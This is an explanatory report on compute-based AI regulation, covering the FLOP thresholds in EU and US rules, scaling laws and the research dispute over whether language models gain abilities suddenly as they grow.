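# Regulating AI models by size: compute thresholds and the evidence for emergent capabilities

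## Training compute, scaling laws and the meaning of "emergent"

A compute threshold is a legal cutoff based on the amount of computation used to train an AI model. Models above the threshold, or the companies that make them, are subject to additional legal duties. The European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, and American rules use 10^26. One argument for such thresholds is that larger models can gain abilities, some of them dangerous, that smaller models lack and that nobody predicted. Judging that argument requires understanding how training compute is calculated, how a formula relates it to prediction error, and what "emergent" means.

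### Parameters, data and training compute

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. During training, the model receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts every parameter slightly to make the correct token more probable, and the process repeats over billions or trillions of tokens. Programmers write only the learning procedure, so the finished model's abilities are "discovered, not designed", in the words of an explainer by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

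The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: a single arithmetic step such as one addition or one multiplication. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the usual way of counting them. Passing one token through a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations, because each parameter enters one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change costs about twice as much, or 4N. That makes six operations per parameter per token, and for D tokens:

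C ≈ 6 × N × D

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters released that year, on 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 405 × 10^9 times 15.6 × 10^12 is about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the figure Meta gives. That is almost four times the European threshold and well under half the American one. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, so the same rule gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues, lists 3.14 × 10^23.

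The rule leaves out the compute used to relate each token to the earlier tokens in its context. For Llama 3.1 405B, at the context length of about 8,000 tokens that Meta used in its main training stage, Kaplan and colleagues' fuller formula gives an estimate only about 4% higher.

A second way to calculate total training compute is to multiply the number of chips by the running time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed actually achieved. Meta ran up to 16,384 chips at roughly 400 trillion operations per second each. At that rate, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 67 days of continuous running.

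The European Commission (2025) accepts both methods in its guidelines for providers and allows an error of 30% either way. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore have crossed 10^25. Under the guidelines, the total includes fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic training data, even samples that the developer discards. It does not include safety testing, failed experiments, or the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one.

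Parameter count is the older meaning of a model's "size", and it can be a poor guide to training compute. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, and N in the formula counts only those. *UberWeb* (2026) lists Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for any one token. Training it on 17 trillion tokens took about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Trinity Large has nearly as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B, but it took about a thirtieth of the compute and falls below the European threshold.

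### Loss and scaling laws

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. If the model assigns probability p to the correct token, the loss on that token is −ln p, which is zero when p is 1, about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. Researchers average the loss over a large sample of text not used in training.

Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that average loss fell along a regular curve. When the developer splits the budget well between parameters and data, loss is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is training compute. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the loss by about 0.89, and this pattern holds over many orders of magnitude. A fitted formula of this kind is called a scaling law.

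Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a more informative version to more than 400 models:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the last is the loss added by limited training data. With a fixed compute budget C = 6ND, a developer can reduce one of these two terms only by increasing the other. If the developer chooses N and D to minimize loss, both rise as powers of C, and the loss above E falls as C to the power −αβ/(α+β).

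The two groups disagreed about how to split a larger compute budget between parameters and training tokens. For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow about equally. They attributed the difference partly to the earlier group's use of one learning-rate schedule for runs of every length, which made shorter training look worse than it was. To test their conclusion, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute budget as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Ranking the two models by parameters would have put them in the wrong order, because Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tasks, including by more than seven points on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge.

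Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio is best only for reaching the lowest loss on a fixed training budget. A company that expects heavy use will often train a small model for much longer, since a small model is cheaper to run. One language model in the Commission's worked examples has 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, or 60,000 tokens per parameter.

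Scaling laws are good enough to plan expensive projects. Meta fitted its own scaling law to runs no larger than 10^22 FLOP, extrapolated to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and got a recommended size of 402 billion parameters, which is why its model has 405 billion. Scaling laws are still fits to past data, though, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Hoffmann formula describes the original experiments well but predicts held-out runs less accurately as the gap in compute between the two widens.

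### Why loss does not reveal abilities

Regulators care about what a model can do, such as finding a flaw in banking software, and average loss gives little direct information about that. It pools hundreds of thousands of predictions, mostly of ordinary words, so a large improvement on a rare kind of text hardly changes it. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that two models can have the same average loss even when their losses are spread very differently across tokens. They trained a small neural network to forecast scores on 66 tasks from the probabilities of individual tokens. Its forecasts were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the standard method of fitting an S-shaped curve to average loss. A version of the same network given only averages also did worse, which suggests that the improvement did not come only from using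 a more flexible model.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores on 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and fell, fluctuated erratically, showed no trend, or stayed low and then climbed steeply. The 39% should not be taken as a general rate, because the pattern for a task can differ between experiments. Commonsense QA, a test of everyday reasoning, behaved erratically in one set of experiments and followed a clean curve in another. BoolQ, a test made up of yes-or-no questions, appeared to have no trend in one set of experiments only because the models were too similar in loss for a trend to show.

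Some forecasts have succeeded. Meta forecast Llama's score on ARC Challenge, a science exam, by using compute to predict the loss on the correct answers, then using that loss to predict accuracy. The forecast extrapolated across four orders of magnitude of compute and was only slightly low. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work in which accuracy follows a simple power law in compute under controlled conditions, but notes that later training stages can shift scores considerably without any change in the main stage's compute. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes loss as a dependable guide to capability as long as the training data stay the same, and adds that careful choice of metric removes some, but not all, of the irregularity in task scores.

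Forecasting therefore works best for a known test within one family of models. But a government has to regulate models from rival companies, trained on different and often secret data, and the abilities that worry it most may have no test yet.

### Three meanings of "emergent"

The term "emergence" came to AI from the study of complex systems. In 1972 the physicist Philip Anderson argued in his essay "More Is Different" that large collections of simple parts need concepts and laws of their own. Water, for example, is wet, although a single water molecule is not. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, a review that runs from physics to sociology, defines emergence by such new properties of the whole. He says that people often associate traits such as unpredictability and discontinuity with emergence, but that nobody has established either as necessary. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in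 *Large Language Models and Emergence*, give the example of a fluid, which engineers can describe by its pressure and mass without tracking molecules. That description works even if the fluid undergoes no abrupt change.

Other writers call an ability emergent when nobody trained the model for it. Researchers have used the word this way for legal reasoning, analogies and arithmetic in models trained mainly to predict the next token. CSET notes that emergence in this sense is the norm in deep learning, since developers don't specify a network's abilities one by one. Krakauer and colleagues are wary of this usage because the training text is so vast that it may contain plenty of instruction in the supposedly untrained skill, and outsiders can rarely check.

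The sense of "emergent" that matters for regulation concerns scale. CSET traces it from Anderson through the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who wrote of "qualitative changes that arise from quantitative increases in scale", to Wei and colleagues. Their paper defined emergent abilities as those absent from smaller models and present in larger ones, which therefore "cannot be predicted by simply extrapolating" from the smaller models' performance. In its examples, scores stayed near chance over a range of model sizes and then rose sharply.

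Only this last claim, of a sudden and unpredicted rise with scale, is in serious dispute, and resolving it would not settle the others. Krakauer and colleagues argue that a jump in a test score is evidence of emergence in the physicists' sense only if something inside the network has reorganised. They compare the jump to a computer program that fails until its final loop is in place, where the result changes abruptly but no one calls the program emergent.

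Suddenness and unpredictability are also separate properties. Researchers might foresee a sharp rise in a capability by tracking a related quantity that improves smoothly. Even a gradual improvement can surprise everyone if no one was measuring it. Unpredictability is the greater worry for safety. CSET gives the example of a model that, at a certain scale, becomes able to find and exploit critical software flaws before anyone has prepared defences.

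### What a threshold does in law

Crossing a compute threshold triggers duties but does not by itself forbid anyone to train, sell or use a model. In the EU, for example, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is "presumed" to have high-impact capabilities, and so to pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 51*). Its provider must then assess and reduce risks to safety and fundamental rights, and the risk of losing control over the model, according to the Commission's overview of the guidelines. The provider can contest the classification, and the Commission accepts or rejects its arguments. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

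Sanctions apply when a provider breaches its duties, so a large model whose provider meets its obligations can stay on sale. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Under the guidelines, the higher of the two sums applies.

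Compute has a practical advantage as a trigger because developers know it early, whereas capability tests have to wait for a model to test. Developers reserve chips months ahead, and Recital 112, as shown on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* page, relies on this planning when it calls for providers to notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. But the Commission has described training compute as an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* quotes this phrase from the Commission's discussion of a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, which helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose.

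The case for size-based rules rests partly on the claim that abilities appear suddenly as models grow. If dangerous abilities do appear this way, tests of small models would not predict them, and the largest models deserve examination before release. If abilities grow smoothly instead, the largest models may still be the most capable and the sensible place to look first, provided that compute keeps tracking capability. Whether abilities appear abruptly is therefore a separate question from whether size is a sound trigger for scrutiny.

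## 2020–2022: Some abilities appear only in larger models

The claim that abilities emerge with scale arose from exceptions to a regular pattern. The scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues published at OpenAI in January 2020 still held for the largest models they trained. Given enough data, doubling the number of parameters reduced the loss by about 5%. Changing the network's shape, for example from deep and narrow to shallow and wide, altered the loss by only a few percent. Kaplan and colleagues expected larger models to keep improving. However, their evidence was about loss, while OpenAI's next large project tested models on specific tasks.

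### GPT-3 and three-digit addition

Four months later, Brown, Mann and colleagues presented GPT-3 in eight sizes in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). They tested it mainly by "few-shot" prompting, in which the prompt contains some solved examples followed by a new problem, and the model's parameters stay fixed. For arithmetic, they used 50 examples and 2,000 random problems of each kind, and counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right. The table gives few-shot accuracy on two kinds of addition and on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz.

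| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.3 × 10^20 | 2.0% | 0.15% | 7.0% |
| 350 million | 6.4 × 10^20 | 4.1% | 0.45% | 16.3% |
| 760 million | 1.4 × 10^21 | 3.5% | 0.30% | 26.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.4 × 10^21 | 4.5% | 0.55% | 32.1% |
| 2.7 billion | 4.8 × 10^21 | 8.9% | 0.75% | 42.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 11.9% | 0.90% | 51.6% |
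| 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 | 55.5% | 8.4% | 57.5% |
| 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 | 100% | 80.4% | 71.2% |

TriviaQA scores rose with each increase in model size. On three-digit addition, the six smallest models each solved at most 18 of the 2,000 problems, the 13-billion-parameter model solved 168, and the largest solved about 1,600. Accuracy on two-digit addition began to rise steeply at a smaller model size. The largest model solved only about 25% of four-digit addition problems and 9–10% of five-digit ones.

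The largest model does not appear to have memorised most of the answers. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their three-digit problems and found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. Many of the wrong answers also contained mistakes such as a missed carry, which suggests that the model was attempting the calculation.

Arithmetic was unusual, since Brown and colleagues described the scaling on most tasks as relatively smooth. Accuracy at restoring words whose letters had been rotated rose gradually with model size, from 4.6% to 37.9%. Every model failed at restoring reversed words, with the largest scoring 0.44%.

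The choice of model sizes exaggerates the jump in the table. Each of the first six steps multiplies the number of parameters by between 1.7 and 2.8, but the last multiplies it by more than 13, and most of the rise in accuracy on three-digit addition occurs in that last step. The uneven spacing does not explain the whole jump, because accuracy had already risen ninefold between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters.

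### Predictable loss and unpredictable abilities

Two years after the scaling-law paper, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic based a policy argument on results like these in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. Five of them had also co-written both OpenAI papers.

"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" argued that large models have predictable average performance but unpredictable specific abilities. A company can estimate how much a larger model will cost and how far its loss will fall, which makes the investment less risky and speeds up development. But no one can list in advance what the model will be able to do, so the consequences of releasing it are hard to foresee. Both can be true because average loss hides changes on individual tasks, much as seasonal averages hide daily swings in the weather.

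Ganguli and colleagues gave two examples of abrupt change besides GPT-3's addition. On MMLU, the exam of academic knowledge, the smaller versions of DeepMind's Gopher scored under 30%, where guessing gives 25%, and the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%. Google's program-writing models solved 6% of problems at 68 billion parameters and 13% at 138 billion, after improving very little over the previous hundredfold increase in size. The programming example is the weakest of the three because a model that solves 6% of problems already has some of the ability.

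These abilities are harmless, but Ganguli and colleagues warned that harmful ones might appear in the same way, and that studies of smaller models might not reveal them. They also tested whether their models could predict if a defendant will reoffend, a use the models weren't designed for and one they thought language models should never have. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring tool, on the same Florida data. When the prompt mentioned race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.2 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, a worse ratio than COMPAS's. Accuracy grew with model size without a dramatic jump, so the experiment is evidence that abilities can go unnoticed until someone tests for them, which is a separate problem from abilities appearing abruptly.

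Few outsiders could run such tests. In early 2022, the largest freely downloadable language models had between 6 and 20 billion parameters, while companies had announced models with 100 to 530 billion. Ganguli and colleagues recommended that governments and others build computing facilities where academic and public researchers could study large models. They wrote that GPT-3 had cost several million dollars to train, far less than the billions spent on large physics experiments.

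### The definition and the list of emergent abilities

In June 2022 *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* supplied the definition that was central to the later dispute. Jason Wei and his colleagues at Google, DeepMind, Stanford and the University of North Carolina mostly collected results that others had published. They plotted scores against training compute. The scores stayed near chance and then rose sharply, a pattern they compared to a phase transition in physics, such as water freezing.

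Their few-shot evidence came from five families of models: GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. The largest was PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about eight times the compute of GPT-3. They illustrated the pattern with eight tasks:

- arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers
- converting text from the International Phonetic Alphabet
- unscrambling words
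- answering questions in Persian
- answering questions truthfully (TruthfulQA)
- relating concepts such as compass directions to a grid drawn in text
- MMLU
- Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences

On the arithmetic task, GPT-3 models scored near zero until about 2 × 10^22 FLOP and LaMDA models until about 10^23, so LaMDA needed roughly five times as much compute. On MMLU, models from three families scored no better than chance at around 10^22 FLOP but clearly above it at 3–5 × 10^23.

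Word in Context required the most compute. GPT-3 and Chinchilla stayed at chance even in their largest versions. Brown and colleagues had suggested that the cause was GPT-3's design, because it reads text only from left to right, and they proposed training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. PaLM kept the left-to-right design. It was at chance with 62 billion parameters and 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP, but above chance with 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. This is good evidence that a smaller model's failure can mislead even experts about what a larger model of the same design can do.

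Wei and colleagues also counted techniques as emergent if they helped only large models. In chain-of-thought prompting, the examples in the prompt show intermediate steps, and the model writes out its own steps before answering. On mathematical word problems, this did no better than ordinary prompting until LaMDA's training compute reached about 10^23 FLOP. Instruction tuning, further training on many tasks phrased as instructions, made models trained with 7 × 10^21 FLOP or less perform worse, but improved those trained with 10^23. Anthropic researchers asked models whether their own proposed answers were true, and this beat standard ways of measuring confidence only in the largest model, trained with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

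Other techniques worked at much smaller scales. Training a model to write its working on a "scratchpad" helped with eight-digit addition from about 9 × 10^19 FLOP. The scales on Wei and colleagues' list therefore span a factor of about 28,000, from the scratchpad to Word in Context, and all are below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The list supports the idea that new abilities can appear with scale, but it doesn't justify setting a legal threshold at any particular number.

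Wei and colleagues were cautious about explaining the jumps. On six of the tasks, the loss on the correct answer was already improving in models that still scored near chance. They thus anticipated the later objection that the jumps come from how researchers score answers. But they noted that giving partial credit did not remove the jumps on the three tasks where they tried it, and that jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tests. They had no method for predicting the scale at which a score would start to rise.

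### Steady and breakthrough tasks in BIG-bench

The largest source of examples was BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks contributed by 450 authors from 132 institutions. The tasks covered subjects including linguistics, mathematics and common sense, and the organisers wanted problems they believed were beyond the models of the time. They tested models ranging from millions to hundreds of billions of parameters.

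*Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), a thesis-length account by one of the contributors, reports that tasks relying heavily on knowledge or memorisation improved gradually and predictably. Tasks with sudden "breakthroughs" usually involved several steps or components, or used a brittle metric, meaning a score that can change sharply with a small change in the answer. GPT-3's results fit this pattern, with quiz scores rising steadily and multi-digit addition scores rising sharply. Wei and colleagues pointed out that a model passes information through a fixed number of layers, so a calculation with many sequential steps may require a model of some minimum depth.

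It is less clear how common breakthroughs were. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* reports that most BIG-bench tasks improved smoothly. Wei and colleagues sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand, using results from GPT-3, LaMDA and PaLM, and their lists give a different picture:

| Pattern as models grew | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Improved smoothly | 58 |
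| Near chance, then well above it | 67 |
| No model better than chance | 45 |
| Other, including noisy or incomplete results | 40 |

Of the 67 emergent tasks, 42 rose above chance only with PaLM. The authors had no exact rule for "near chance", so the sorting involved judgement, but two of them had to agree on every task they labelled emergent.

Their lists also complicate the explanation based on multi-step problems. Analogies, social reasoning and understanding emotions were among the categories with the highest share of emergent tasks, while arithmetic and mathematics had relatively low shares. On many multi-step tasks, every model still performed at chance. Wei and colleagues concluded that no clear trend separated the emergent tasks from the others. A regulator could not have used task type to predict which abilities would appear next.

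### Few models and many differences between them

All this evidence came from a small number of models. The Gopher results that Wei and colleagues used had nothing between 7 billion and 280 billion parameters, a 43-fold gap in compute. For Chinchilla the gap was 66-fold. With no models in between, a gradual rise in scores looks the same as a sudden jump. The compute figure given for each ability is that of the first tested model to beat chance, so the actual threshold may have been anywhere between that model and the next smaller one tested.

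Developers had also trained only one model of each size. A network's starting parameters are random, so a second run with the same settings might have acquired the ability earlier, later or not at all. Researchers examined this possibility in experiments in 2025 and 2026.

The larger models also differed in ways other than size. All the GPT-3 models saw the same number of tokens, so parameters and compute rose together and the results don't show their separate effects. In the LaMDA family, the amount of data changed as well. The 29-billion-parameter model trained on 132 billion tokens, and the next largest, which was the first to do arithmetic, had more than twice as many parameters and more than twice as much data.

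On 14 BIG-bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA did not, although both were bigger and had used more compute. Wei and colleagues suggested that PaLM had better training data, with more code and more languages than LaMDA's, and that splitting numbers into single digits may have helped. They could not test these explanations separately because retraining the models would have cost too much.

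Developers later brought some of the listed abilities to smaller models. One study had found that instruction tuning needed about 68 billion parameters, but another group soon achieved similar behaviour with 11 billion by using a different design. OpenAI then used human feedback to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose answers people rated above those of much larger models. Wei and colleagues accepted that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed. A compute threshold based on the first model to show a dangerous skill could therefore miss later, smaller models with the same skill.

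The claim that these abilities were "unpredictable" also rested on limited evidence. Wei and colleagues looked back at published scores and judged that nobody could have extrapolated the later rise from the earlier scores. Apart from cases such as Word in Context, they had few forecasts to compare with the results.

### Abilities that get worse with scale

Some scores fell as models grew. This happened on five of the BIG-bench tasks in Wei and colleagues' lists, most of them tests of social bias. To find more such tasks, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues ran a public contest with cash prizes, reported in *Inverse Scaling* (2023). They tested the entries on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind trained with 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. Of 99 submissions, 11 won a prize, all in the lowest of the three prize categories.

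People found the winning tasks easy. In one, the model must copy a sentence containing a spelling mistake, which larger models were more likely to correct. In another, the prompt redefines π as 462, and the model must answer a question that depends on the new value. McKenzie and colleagues suggested that larger models rely more heavily on patterns from their training text, even when the prompt contradicts them. Other tasks included misleading examples. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes one called hindsight neglect, in which the model must judge whether a bet was worth taking. In every example, the good bets happen to win and the bad ones lose. The final question describes a bet whose result did not match its odds, and a model that has learned to look only at results gets it wrong.

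Many of these trends did not last. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that scores on six of the eleven tasks fell and then recovered once the models were large enough. With a single solved example added to the prompt, the trend on every task became either U-shaped or flat. On a task where the prompt includes an instruction to ignore any later instructions, performance instead improved with scale and then got worse. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that even the direction of a trend in small models may not hold in larger ones, which is a problem for any safety test that relies on extrapolation.

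Newer models still show the effect on some questions. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) examined open models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters and found that larger ones did worse on 115 problems. The share of such problems ranged from 3.9% in the science and mathematics part of MMLU to 11.3% in BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions.

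## 2023–2024: Are the jumps produced by the way ability is measured?

The jumps that researchers reported up to 2022 were jumps in scores, which depend on how answers are marked as well as on what the model can do. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), three computer scientists at Stanford University, proposed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that models improve smoothly as they grow, and that certain scoring rules make this improvement look like a sudden jump.

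### How a steady improvement can look like a jump

The argument starts from scaling laws. Suppose that the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters N, with c and a as positive constants:

loss = (c/N)^a

Loss is −ln p, so the chance p of getting one token right is

p = exp(−(c/N)^a)

This rises smoothly towards 1 as N grows. Now suppose that an answer is L tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If the tokens are independent of one another, the chance of a fully correct answer is

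accuracy ≈ p^L

The table works this out for answers of ten tokens.

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 0.36 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 2 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 1 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.5 | 59.9% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90.4% |

Raising the chance of getting each token right from 50% to 70% adds less than three points to the final score, while raising it from 90% to 99% adds 55 points. Someone who saw only the last column would conclude that the ability was absent and then appeared.

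The same calculation applies to model size. If a is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, a hundredfold increase in parameters cuts the loss per token to a tenth. A model that got half its tokens right would then get 93% right, and its accuracy on ten-token answers would rise from 0.1% to 50%. The formula also implies that longer answers need larger models. With the same a, reaching a given accuracy on ten-token answers takes 100 times as many parameters as reaching it on one-token answers. This fits the GPT-3 results of 2020, in which two-digit addition began to improve at a smaller model size than three-digit addition.

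Multiple-choice tests usually have one-token answers, so they need a different explanation. A question is usually scored 1 if the model gives its highest probability to the correct option, and 0 otherwise. If there are two options, raising the correct option's probability from 49% to 51% changes the score from 0 to 1. But a test averages many questions, so its score jumps only if the correct option becomes the most probable one on many of them at about the same model size.

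Small tests exaggerate both effects. A test with 100 problems cannot measure a success rate below 1%, and a model that solves one problem in a thousand has a 90% chance of scoring zero on it.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that tokens are not independent. A missed carry in addition, for example, can make more than one digit wrong. They used the formula as an approximation and tested whether real models behaved roughly as it predicted.

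### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested arithmetic on the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered to the public, which had from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. When only fully correct answers counted, accuracy on answers of four or five digits rose sharply with model size. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. Edit distance is roughly L(1 − p), where L is the length of the answer in tokens and p is the probability of getting each token right, so for a given length it falls in proportion to the error rate per token. By this measure, the models improved smoothly with size.

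They then went back to the all-or-nothing score and generated more test problems. Every model now scored above chance, including those that had seemed unable to do the task. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L implies.

None of these four models had between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, but the eight GPT-3 sizes from 2020 allow a check of that range. If their accuracy on three-digit addition was p^3, where p is the accuracy on each digit, p was about 11% for the smallest model, 21% at 6.7 billion parameters, 44% at 13 billion and 93% at 175 billion. This rise is much gentler than the rise from 0.15% to 80% in the published scores. But p still doubles between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, after rising by a factor of only 1.8 over the previous fiftyfold increase in size. The calculation is crude, because some of the answers have four digits and errors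 in neighbouring digits are linked, but it suggests that the scoring rule explains much of this jump, though perhaps not all of it.

The second test was a survey of BIG-bench, which had supplied most of the claimed cases. Schaeffer and colleagues gave each combination of task, metric and model family an "emergence score", which compares the total change across model sizes with the typical change from one size to the next. Of 39 metrics, at most five showed possible emergence. Jason Wei, who led *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, had also labelled BIG-bench cases by hand. More than 92% of the cases he labelled emergent used either the multiple-choice score described above or exact string match, which requires the whole answer to be right.

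The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks used those two metrics. Metrics used for most tasks would account for most emergent cases even if the choice of metric made no difference. Better evidence came from changing the metric on a fixed set of outputs. Google's LaMDA models showed jumps on several multiple-choice tasks, but the jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the same outputs with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options.

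They also warned that some of the jumps could be due to chance. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and results from about ten model families, which makes nearly 90,000 combinations. With that many noisy curves, a few will look like sudden breakthroughs.

In the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created jumps in image models, where researchers had not reported any. One family of networks compressed small photographs and then rebuilt them, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead measured the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff, the curve stayed flat and then rose steeply. Another family learned to recognise handwritten characters. Its accuracy on single characters improved gradually, but it appeared to gain an ability suddenly when it scored a point only for getting several characters in a row right.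 A scoring rule can therefore create the pattern by itself in networks of several designs, but the test does not show how often this happened in language models.

The paper's conclusion is more modest than its title. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that they were not ruling out emergent abilities in large language models, only arguing that some of the reported ones appeared to be products of the analysis. They could not query PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, which were private, and they accepted that some abilities might appear abruptly for other reasons.

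### Why the all-or-nothing score may be the relevant one

Wei replied on his blog the following month. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023), he accepted that some tasks improve smoothly under a softer metric, but argued that people often care about the strict one. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. Although 37 is closer than −2.591, giving it partial credit would be arbitrary and would be little help in judging whether the model can add.

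Wei also answered two objections to the graphs. Some critics had suggested that the jumps come from plotting model size on a logarithmic axis, so he redrew one graph on a linear axis and still found a spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters. Others had pointed out that the curve would surely be continuous if someone trained enough models of intermediate size. Wei thought this reasonable, but replied that the curve would still be flat up to some size, and that nobody could predict the later rise by extending the flat part.

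In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak compared a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump grows steadily with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle goes from almost nothing to near certainty over a short period. Barak agreed with Schaeffer and colleagues about the mathematics but did not conclude that every emergent ability was a mirage. Many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, consist of a series of steps in which one mistake can ruin the result, so the sharp curve reflects a real feature of the task.

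Many harmful tasks have the same structure. Suppose that breaking into a computer network takes ten steps, all of which must succeed. A model that manages each step half the time will succeed in about one attempt in a thousand, and a model that manages each step 90% of the time will succeed in about one attempt in three. Even if the improvement on each step was gradual, the network's defenders would face a negligible threat from one model and a serious threat from a later one.

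The all-or-nothing score can also understate the danger of weaker models. A skilled attacker can carry out the steps a model gets wrong, so a model that completes eight of the ten is already useful. An attacker who can tell whether an attempt has worked can also keep trying. With a success rate of one in a thousand, 1,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Whether a safety test should use this score therefore depends on who would use the model, how much help they need and how many failures they can tolerate.

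### Thresholds that remain under continuous scores

If scoring rules caused all the jumps, every jump would disappear under a continuous metric. Wei pointed to exceptions in the 2022 results. Some tasks still showed jumps when models received partial credit, and when models converted text from the International Phonetic Alphabet, the loss itself had a large kink that would have been hard to predict.

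Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, provided more systematic evidence in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, for up to 3 trillion tokens. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens, ran the copies on 12 tests, and plotted the scores against loss instead of size or compute. On each test, the scores of models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for longer performed like a larger one with the same loss.

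Scores on eight of the tests, including TriviaQA, improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. On these, models of all three sizes performed no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, after which their scores climbed gradually. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens each, and their scores on the same four tests stayed close to the level of guessing.

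The MMLU and C-Eval scores were based on multiple-choice accuracy, the kind of metric that Schaeffer and colleagues had blamed for the jumps. Du and colleagues therefore rescored both tests with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and the threshold remained under both metrics.

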